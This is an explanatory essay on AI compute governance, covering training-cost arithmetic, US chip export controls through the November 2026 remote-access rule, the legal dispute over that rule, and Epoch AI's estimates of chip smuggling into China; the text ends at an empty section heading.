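# Whether controls on computing power, training data and code hosting can limit who develops AI

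## What it takes to train a model and what a control on it could achieve

Controls on the inputs to artificial intelligence (AI) are legal or commercial restrictions on the things a developer needs to build an AI model: specialised chips, training data, code, and often an existing model to start from. The best-known are the rules the United States introduced in October 2022 to keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese organisations. Limits on copying data and the removal of code or models from public websites are also controls of this kind. One precedent is the United States' attempt, from the 1970s to the 1990s, to control cryptography, the techniques for keeping messages secret. The success of such controls is a matter of degree and depends on whom they stop, from doing what, for how long and with what drawbacks.

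### The inputs

An AI model consists of a mathematical structure and a very long list of numbers, its parameters. Training sets the values of these numbers, which are called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, uses a very large body of data. A language model is pretrained mostly on text, and the training software adjusts its weights a little at a time to make it better at predicting what comes next. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on much less data, so that it follows instructions or does a particular job well.

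*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to training a model: computing power, data and algorithms. Computing power, or compute, comes mostly from specialised chips, usually measured against Nvidia's H100. Data ranges from web pages to examples that paid workers write or grade. Algorithms are the model's design and training method, implemented as code. All of this requires skilled people, and sometimes their ideas lead to an advance without more data or compute. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about as much of both as earlier researchers.

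A developer can also start with someone else's finished model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, usually from a hosting platform (a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face that stores and distributes code, models or datasets). Fine-tuning that model takes far less compute than pretraining a new one. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, requires access to those outputs but not to the weights. Both methods give a newcomer part of the benefit of a pretraining run that someone else paid for.

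### How much computing power a training run needs

Researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, warns against confusing this quantity with FLOP per second, which is the speed of a chip. For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts the training text. The 6 comes from counting operations. As the model makes a prediction about one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, so four more operations. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and N is then that fraction.)

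For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An H100 in a well-run cluster does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, well below its advertised peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, the run needs about 4.4 million H100-hours. Ten thousand chips would finish in 18 days, a thousand in six months and a hundred in five years. Analysts convert other hardware into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute.

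The final training run would cost about $12.9 million at an H100 rental price of $2.95 an hour, the figure given by EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) at the end of November 2026. The estimate depends on how prices are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put completed rentals in mid-October at $2.74 and the median advertised rate at $3.53, which gives a range of $12.0 million to $15.4 million. Heim's cost estimates of April 2024 assumed $1.80 an hour, which Heim called optimistic. The comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the chip has become cheaper to rent as it has aged. These totals exclude salaries, data and the experiments that precede the final run.

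The cost of a training run rises in proportion to the FLOP it uses. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $20 million at $2.95 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $205 million. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to notify the government of runs at that level, until a later order revoked it in January 2025.

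The compute used to train frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time, has grown very fast. Sastry and colleagues report that training compute for notable models has doubled about every six months since 2010. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, and companies covered the difference by spending more. A developer with a fixed budget therefore falls further behind the frontier each year. But any given level of capability also gets cheaper to reach, because gains in algorithmic efficiency reduce the compute needed to train a model to that level.

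### What makes an input controllable

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties determine how well a government can control an input. The input should be detectable, so that outsiders can tell who has it; excludable, so that someone can deny it to others; quantifiable, so that a rule can set a limit and an inspector can check it; and available from only a few suppliers. They rate the inputs and the trained model as follows.

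| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute gets the top mark in every row, which is easy to accept for very large runs. A standard server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the ten thousand chips in the example would need nearly 13 megawatts before cooling, plus a large enough building and grid connection. The same run on a thousand chips would take longer but need only about 1.3 megawatts, which would be much less noticeable. Detectability therefore depends on the size of the run and how quickly the developer wants to finish it. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its computers are doing. Ansari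 (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. However, those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method against users who disguise their work. Datasets, code and weights are even harder to detect because they are files that a person can carry out of a building on a drive.

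People can be excluded from using chips because chips are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it or turn a customer away, and while one user occupies its capacity, nobody else can use it. Governments build on this with export controls, which require a government licence before an item, software or technical knowledge goes to a foreign place or person. The weak points are diversion, in which a lawfully sold item is moved to a place or user for which no licence was given, and remote access, in which someone uses chips in another place over a network without possessing them.

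Excluding others from data, code and weights depends on keeping them secret. A company that doesn't release its weights can exclude others for as long as its security holds. Once a file is published, as Sastry and colleagues point out, anyone can copy and reshare it at almost no cost, even if the original host deletes it. Their example is the US government's failure in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. The "medium" ratings for the excludability of data and trained models are therefore a little misleading. They seem to average the very different cases of secret and public files, and a single leak or theft can make a secret file public.

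Compute is easy to measure in principle. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speeds, and a developer can calculate the FLOP of a run before it starts. In practice, Ansari notes, regulators in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on the figures developers report and have no independent technical means of checking them. Data is easy to count in tokens, but its quality and type also matter and cannot be reduced to one number. The size of a model's weights file is also a poor guide to what the model can do.

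The remaining targets for a control are the suppliers. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. It depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. A government that can influence these three firms can influence most of the world's supply. This influence lasts only while foreign availability is low, meaning that buyers cannot get the item from suppliers outside the controlling country's reach. Ansari thinks this window is narrowing. Meters built into chips to count their operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely, which could be as long as the window lasts.

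Data has a great many suppliers. Trained models get a "high" in this row, presumably because only tens of organisations worked at the frontier when Sastry and colleagues wrote. That rating holds only for models whose owners keep the weights private, because anyone who downloads released weights can pass them on.

### Whom a control keeps out, and from what

People who want to prevent broad access to AI can have different aims, and a measure that serves one may do nothing for another.

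Some people want controls to hold back a rival state. A state can spend billions, subsidise its own chip industry, buy through front companies and steal weights, and it could easily afford a $13 million training run. Only the much larger number of chips that frontier work requires might hold it back. Ansari treats states separately from companies and well-resourced non-state groups, and argues that control hardware used against states can realistically be expected to reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, but not to prevent it.

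Others worry about small groups, such as criminals or terrorists. Few of them can find the $13 million to pretrain a model, so price limits them even without a rule. But they have little reason to pretrain a model if they can download one. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and at the November price three dozen H100s rent for about $106 an hour. Controls on large chip purchases would hardly affect such a group. Controls on releasing model weights might, if they are in place before the weights are released.

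A third aim is to keep the number of frontier developers low so that governments have fewer to watch. One proposal would require a licence to use very large amounts of compute. Critics cited by Sastry and colleagues object that licences would create barriers to competition, concentrate power and give established companies a chance to capture the regulator. An export control does not serve this aim particularly well. It does not restrict domestic developers, and it may encourage the rival country to build up its own chipmakers, although some observers reply that China began doing so long before 2022.

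Controls also differ in the activity they are meant to stop. Chip controls fit frontier training best, because it needs so many chips in one place. Smaller runs are harder to control. Executive Order 14110 set a lower reporting threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. At the November price, a run of that size costs about $205,000, which many university departments could pay. A control that covered every such run would also have to cover ordinary computing. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale compute out of any regime, though they concede that some small specialised models could be dangerous.

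A regulator has little hope of finding every copy of a model once the weights are in circulation. Sastry and colleagues give this as a main reason to regulate development as well as deployment. They also argue that one use can do harm far beyond the place where it happens, for instance if a model helps to design a pathogen and the design then spreads. Chips still limit the scale of use, because serving millions of people takes thousands of them. Amazon's cloud business has estimated that 90 percent of its machine-learning workload consists of running models rather than training them. A country short of chips can use a good model, but it cannot offer that model to everyone. For a single user, however, models have become cheaper to use. In 2026 the price of model output plunged even as rental prices for AI chips rose, which Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same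 time*, attributes to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Prevention, delay and higher cost

A control can succeed to different degrees, and each degree calls for its own kind of evidence.

A control prevents a capability if the target does not reach it while the control lasts. Showing this requires evidence that the target wanted the capability, had the money, tried and failed. The absence of a model proves little, because the developer may have had other plans or may be keeping the model secret. One clear success by the target refutes a claim of prevention.

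A control causes delay if its target gets there later than it would have without the control. A one-year gap between American and Chinese models is not a year of delay if the gap was already a year before the control began. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that US limits on advanced computing could push GLM-5.5, a model that the Chinese company Z.AI was expected to release that month, into 2027. To attribute a delay to the control, one would want to see the model arrive late, find signs that a chip shortage rather than an engineering problem held it up, and compare Z.AI with similar companies that had all the chips they wanted.

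Higher cost is the weakest grade and the easiest to measure. The measure is the premium that the target pays for the same compute, through smugglers' prices, the extra electricity that worse chips use or the time engineers spend working around those chips. The premium's effect depends on who pays it. If a control doubled the price of the example run to about $26 million, a start-up might give up, but a state would barely notice.

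Cost and delay are also partly interchangeable. Suppose a developer would have kept level with the frontier, but a control multiplies the price it pays for compute by k. Its budget then buys 1/k as much compute. If frontier compute doubles every T months, the developer trails by T × log₂(k) months. With the six-month doubling time that Sastry and colleagues found, doubling the price would put the developer six months behind, and quadrupling it would put it a year behind. This is only a rough guide, because a larger budget or a more efficient training method would shorten the lag, and a developer that cannot get enough chips at any price would face a longer one.

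A control also harms the country that imposes it. Its chipmakers lose sales, and the targeted country can retaliate, as China did by imposing export controls on raw materials for chipmaking. Closer monitoring of data centres can expose private or commercially sensitive information, and detailed government reports on who is training which models attract spies.

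## How controls on chips and rented computing power work

The United States has built its controls on AI mainly around chips because their supply depends on so few companies. Chip designers include Nvidia and its rivals AMD and Google. Most designers own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel run factories at the leading edge. All three depend on ASML's lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to project the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.

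A government can restrict finished chips, the machines that make them, or both. Restricting chips alone would work only until the target had good factories of its own. The first US rules, of October 2022, therefore covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and certain chipmaking equipment, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, needs allies' help to restrict equipment. The Dutch government, for example, licenses ASML's exports and has never let the company ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.

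Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, so a shipment from there to Shenzhen does not pass through the United States. US export controls still apply to it under the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made items if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced AI chip meets this condition.

### How a licence decision works

A distributor in Singapore that wants to sell H100 servers to a data-centre company in Malaysia would first classify them using the Commerce Control List, which covers the goods, software and technology that BIS controls. Advanced chips come under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under entry 4A090.

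Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. BIS puts countries under a US arms embargo in Group D:5. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Exporting an H100 to any of them requires a licence, while exporting one to Malaysia did not until November 2026.

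The distributor then checks the end user. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence for goods others can buy freely. For advanced chips, a buyer also needs a licence, wherever it operates, if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs a licence just as its parent does.

The last check is the end use. Even a sale that passes the other checks needs a licence if the seller has "knowledge" that the goods will serve a restricted purpose, such as certain weapons programmes. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that such use is highly probable, and a seller who ignores obvious warning signs still needs a licence.

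If any check calls for a licence, the distributor applies to BIS, which consults other departments. Officials start from a published review policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. The government can therefore loosen a control a good deal by changing this policy rather than the list of chips that need a licence, as it did in January 2026.

### The performance threshold

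BIS classifies chips chiefly by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits used to store each number in the calculation. Chips can usually do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives about the same score at either length. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits its peak speed is 1,979 trillion, which gives a TPP of 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a peak speed of 148 trillion at 16 bits, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The main threshold is 4,800, so the H100 scores more than three times the threshold and the H20 just under half of it.

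The threshold has stayed at 4,800 since 2022, but the conditions around it have changed. Nvidia adapted its products each time.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second (16-bit) | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Controlled for China, October 2022 | Controlled for China, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
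| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

### The US chip rules from 2022 to mid-2026

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The link-speed condition targeted large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly share results. Nvidia legally sold China versions of the A100 and H100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, under the names A800 and H800.

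In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to make a chip subject to the controls. BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could have replaced one large chip with several small, efficient ones that each stayed below the limit. The same revision added the headquarters test and extended the licence requirement to many countries outside D:5, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia.

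Nvidia then introduced the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814). Controls began at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more, and at a lower density for chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more. The H20 fell just below the density threshold in the first rule and the TPP threshold in the second.

TPP is also a poor guide to how well a chip runs a finished model. To produce each token for a single user, the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory, so memory speed usually limits how fast it can run. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per weight takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but it reads 4,000 gigabytes per second and could produce at most about 57 tokens a second. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second and could produce at most about 48 tokens. The H100's faster arithmetic matters more when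 it serves many users at once, but the H20 can do much more than 15 percent of the H100's work.

In December 2024, BIS again revised the controls on chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The revision extended them to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

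In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, BIS issued a rule for foundries, which may not know where the chips they make will end up. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and the companies that package chips to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show, for instance, that BIS has approved the designer or that the chip has too few transistors.

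The far more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule came out the same month. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with the lightest terms for close allies and caps for most other countries. It would also have controlled the weights of some advanced models. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and US allies protested against the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Because the rule never took practical effect, it provides no evidence of what worldwide licensing would achieve.

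In April 2025 the administration closed the H20 gap by telling Nvidia directly that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory or link speed, now needed a licence for export to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July the administration reversed course and promised licences, and in August it agreed to grant them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

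In January 2026, BIS went further with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies because it has the same TPP as the H100, 15,824, and its memory runs at 4,800 gigabytes per second. The newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. The H200 still needs a licence, but BIS may now grant one even though the chip has more than three times the TPP that triggered a near-automatic refusal in 2022.

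Guidance in May 2026 dealt with Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries, which are subject to the headquarters test. Because that test concerns who receives the chips, it did not stop a Chinese company from using chips that someone else owned.

### Why remote access was a gap

Suppose the Malaysian data-centre company in the example has no Chinese owners but rents every server to an AI developer in Beijing. The developer's engineers log in over the internet, upload their data, train a model and download the weights. Before November 2026, the sale of the servers would have passed all four checks, because the chips stayed in Malaysia with a Malaysian owner.

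The gap came from BIS's reading of the law. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules. BIS also held that a company exported nothing by letting foreigners use a program on its US server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

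This was a reasonable way to treat ordinary business software in 2009. It was poorly suited to AI training, because a developer needs the result of the computation, not the hardware. In June 2026, two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, proposed the Cloud Security Act to address the problem. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer's complaint that adversaries could dodge the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, but it would not require a licence for anything.

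### The November 2026 rule

BIS released a much stronger measure on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had already reported that the department was completing it while under criticism. Events at Nvidia also influenced the timing. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that his departure heightened concern about Chinese use of rented chips in Southeast Asia.

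The core of the rule is a new end-use check. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it has knowledge that the centre will give access to a "significant volume" of compute and that the beneficiary is headquartered, or has an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement also covers indirect access, such as through a chain of resellers. BIS will review applications case by case.

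A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP, the sum of all the chips' TPPs. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s, which would draw roughly one megawatt before cooling. Running continuously, they would need eight months for the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP example described earlier and more than ten years for a 10^26 FLOP run. Fine-tuning and many university or commercial projects therefore fall below the threshold, while a frontier training run would exceed it many times over.

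A tenant might try to stay under the limit by spreading its work over several sites. BIS partly anticipated this by applying the limit to sets of "linked data centers" as well as to single data centres. Morrison Foerster describe linked centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites that belong to unconnected landlords seem to fall outside that definition, even if one tenant rents from all of them. How much this helps a developer depends on how well it can train across scattered computers.

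The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips are sold, its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if they took no part in the sale. Foreign manufacturers cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into their own products. Export law normally exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but that exemption does not apply here.

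Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The main threat to an operator that ignores the deadline may be losing access to the next generation of chips. That matters much more to a company that plans to expand than to one that plans to run its existing hardware until it wears out.

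BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares online retailers and social media companies much disruption, but it is hard to police because many of the chips that rank videos can be used to train a language model later the same day. A data centre would have to trust its tenant or rely on the workload detection that Ansari describes, which has not been proven to work when tenants deliberately disguise what they are running.

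A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips, though the remote-access check applies to both.

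Private companies do much of the enforcement. Data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes checking whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls them, even through intermediaries. The distributor in Singapore must now find out who owns its Malaysian buyer, who will rent the servers, who owns that tenant and how much compute the tenant will use. BIS also cut the number of ways foundries can clear a chip from a designer in a country that faces a licence requirement. Governments that tolerate evasion may themselves face import restrictions and tighter licensing.

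Finally, the rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including its export classification for model weights. A licence requirement affects only people who apply for a licence or fear getting caught smuggling chips without one, and it doesn't reveal where a chip is.

### The dispute over legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the government power over exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, but did not mention remote access. Some lawmakers concluded that BIS needed explicit authority over it, and the Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 law to provide it. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate also passes it.

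BIS issued its rule under the existing 2018 law. The licence requirement applies to moving the chips, and expected remote use is a reason to require a licence. For chips already in place, BIS relies on the regulations' definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use as well as a change of hands. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, describes the rule less precisely, as treating remote access as an export. The Wiley lawyers judge that BIS has materially narrowed its 2009 position but not entirely overturned it.

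This legal interpretation is strongest for new shipments, since export law has long restricted goods according to their expected use. It is weaker for a data centre that bought its chips lawfully years ago and has only taken on a new tenant. Morrison Foerster also call BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier remote-access deployments "significant but contestable". Operators relied on BIS's published opinions for more than a decade, and they have an interest in denying that they broke any rule.

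Because the rule covers exports, reexports and transfers in a foreign country, on its face it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia that have never left the United States. Gottheimer and Moolenaar's bill is aimed at American cloud providers, but would only encourage them to report.

The rule is harder to challenge in court because Congress exempted export controls under the 2018 law from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual requirement to consult the public first and the usual route to judicial review. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen another BIS rule written outside the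 bureau. This unusual authorship does not by itself make the rule unlawful.

### The case for the rules and industry's objections

The government bases its case on what large amounts of compute make possible, which BIS says includes better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and weaponised disinformation. BIS calls the remote-access rule a "logical extension" of the existing controls, and this argument is hard to fault. If the danger lies in what a developer can compute, it makes little sense to forbid buying a thousand chips but permit renting ten thousand. Anyone who rejects the rule on principle should probably reject the controls on shipments as well.

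Industry's oldest objection is that the controls give markets to foreign competitors. Huang argued in May 2025 that the policy had failed, and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Lost American sales become revenue for Chinese chipmakers, which can spend it on developing better chips. The falling share is good evidence of a cost to Nvidia, but weaker evidence that the controls failed, since they were supposed to reduce sales. The outcome depends on whether Chinese factories can make enough good chips to replace the American ones.

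Companies also complain about how the rules are made. BIS has issued most of them as interim final rules, which take effect before the government has considered public comments. The Semiconductor Industry Association submitted its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) to BIS in March 2025, two months after BIS published the foundry rule it addressed. Comments on the remote-access rule are due by 19 January 2027, less than a month before existing data centres need their licences. The government has a fair reason for haste, because a long consultation would give buyers time to stockpile chips. But frequent changes also cause problems, because a data centre takes years to plan and pay for. Over nine months in 2025 and 2026, US policy on chips for China went from a ban on the H20 to possible approval of the much stronger H200.

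SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since BIS issued its latest rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Part of that may return once operators obtain licences, so the sum is better read as business the rule has put at risk than as a final loss. The disruption falls largely on cloud and server companies outside China, several in countries whose cooperation the United States needs to catch smugglers.

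Security is also an argument for allowing some rentals, because the owner of a Malaysian data centre keeps the chips it rents out. The owner can record who uses them and cut a customer off in a crisis. Neither is possible once a chip has been sent to Beijing. A government that expects Chinese developers to get computing power anyway might therefore prefer that they rent it. Current US policy does not reflect this argument. It requires case-by-case review both for an H200 sold to a company in China and for a large block of H200s rented to the same company in Malaysia, although the United States would keep far more influence over the rented chips.

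## How many chips get past the controls

Smugglers don't report their shipments, so researchers infer how many controlled chips reach China from court cases and the Chinese resale market. The most thorough estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI compute and about 3 percent of the world's, roughly as much as the US developer xAI had at the time.

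Epoch AI's figures imply that China had bought legally or made for itself about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Smuggled chips would make up 20 to 57 percent of the country's AI compute, depending on how many were smuggled. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice US rules generally allowed until November 2026.

### Two estimates of the same quantity

Epoch AI made two estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips reaching users there.

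The diversion estimate is based on indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The 12 remaining cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The second number is larger because one B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as more than two H100s. Two cases make up 89 percent of the H100-equivalents. One involves servers from the American company Supermicro (about 141,000), and the other involves Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company (about 111,000).

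The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Many sellers handled a few dozen chips at a time, though one described an order of 2,000. For 2024 Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through dealers whom reporters could find.

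A rough calculation using the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives 75 dealers selling about 1,560 chips each, or 117,000 chips. Dividing by 0.82 gives about 143,000 for the year. Epoch AI's simulation instead drew thousands of random values from the ranges, and allowed for much larger dealers between April and July 2025, when the H20 needed a licence. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion in sales of banned chips in those months, almost $400 million of it by one seller.

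The diversion method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents (180,000 to 1.6 million), and the resale method gives 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million). Epoch AI averaged the two methods' simulated results, giving more weight to diversion. Averaging narrows the range, which is fully justified only if the methods' errors are unrelated. However, five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the chips in the Financial Times report may have been in the same Supermicro servers that prosecutors later described. The agreement between the methods is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it appears.

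### Why the range is so wide

The largest unknown is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed a detection rate between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent. It had no direct measurement, so it drew on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It expected a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover that person's earlier shipments.

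If the 282,000 chips in the allegations are a fraction d of all smuggled chips, the total is 282,000 ÷ d, provided every allegation is true and every chip reached China. Because neither is certain, Epoch AI discounted the 282,000. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips apparently missing from Megaspeed. Using the midpoints of those ranges reduces the count to about 191,000. A further discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median of 20 percent, reduces it to 153,000.

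| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is true (H100-equivalents) | Rough total after the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |

The last column comes close to the range from the full diversion simulation, so the detection rate accounts for most of the uncertainty. The two big cases also affect the total a lot. If Megaspeed diverted nothing, and the only Supermicro servers to reach China were the $510 million worth (out of $2.5 billion) that prosecutors expressly trace there, the total at a 25 percent detection rate would be only about 190,000. The evidence from Chinese dealers is the main reason to think this is too low.

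Two earlier estimates are somewhat smaller. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, extended their work to 2025.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
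| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

Epoch AI's chip counts are 24 to 30 percent higher, but its totals in H100-equivalents are 54 percent higher in both years because it assumed that smugglers carried newer models. Court documents and the Financial Times both support its assumption that about half the chips in 2025 were Blackwells. The broad agreement on chip counts is weak evidence that the counts are right, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its resale estimate.

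The controls raise the price of the chips that get past them. Epoch AI estimates that they resell for perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In one case a dealer sold chips worth about $50 million for $103 million, and in another, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a developer that bought all its compute at one and a half to two times the normal price would fall behind by about four to six months. A developer that smuggled only a third of its chips would fall behind by less.

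### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

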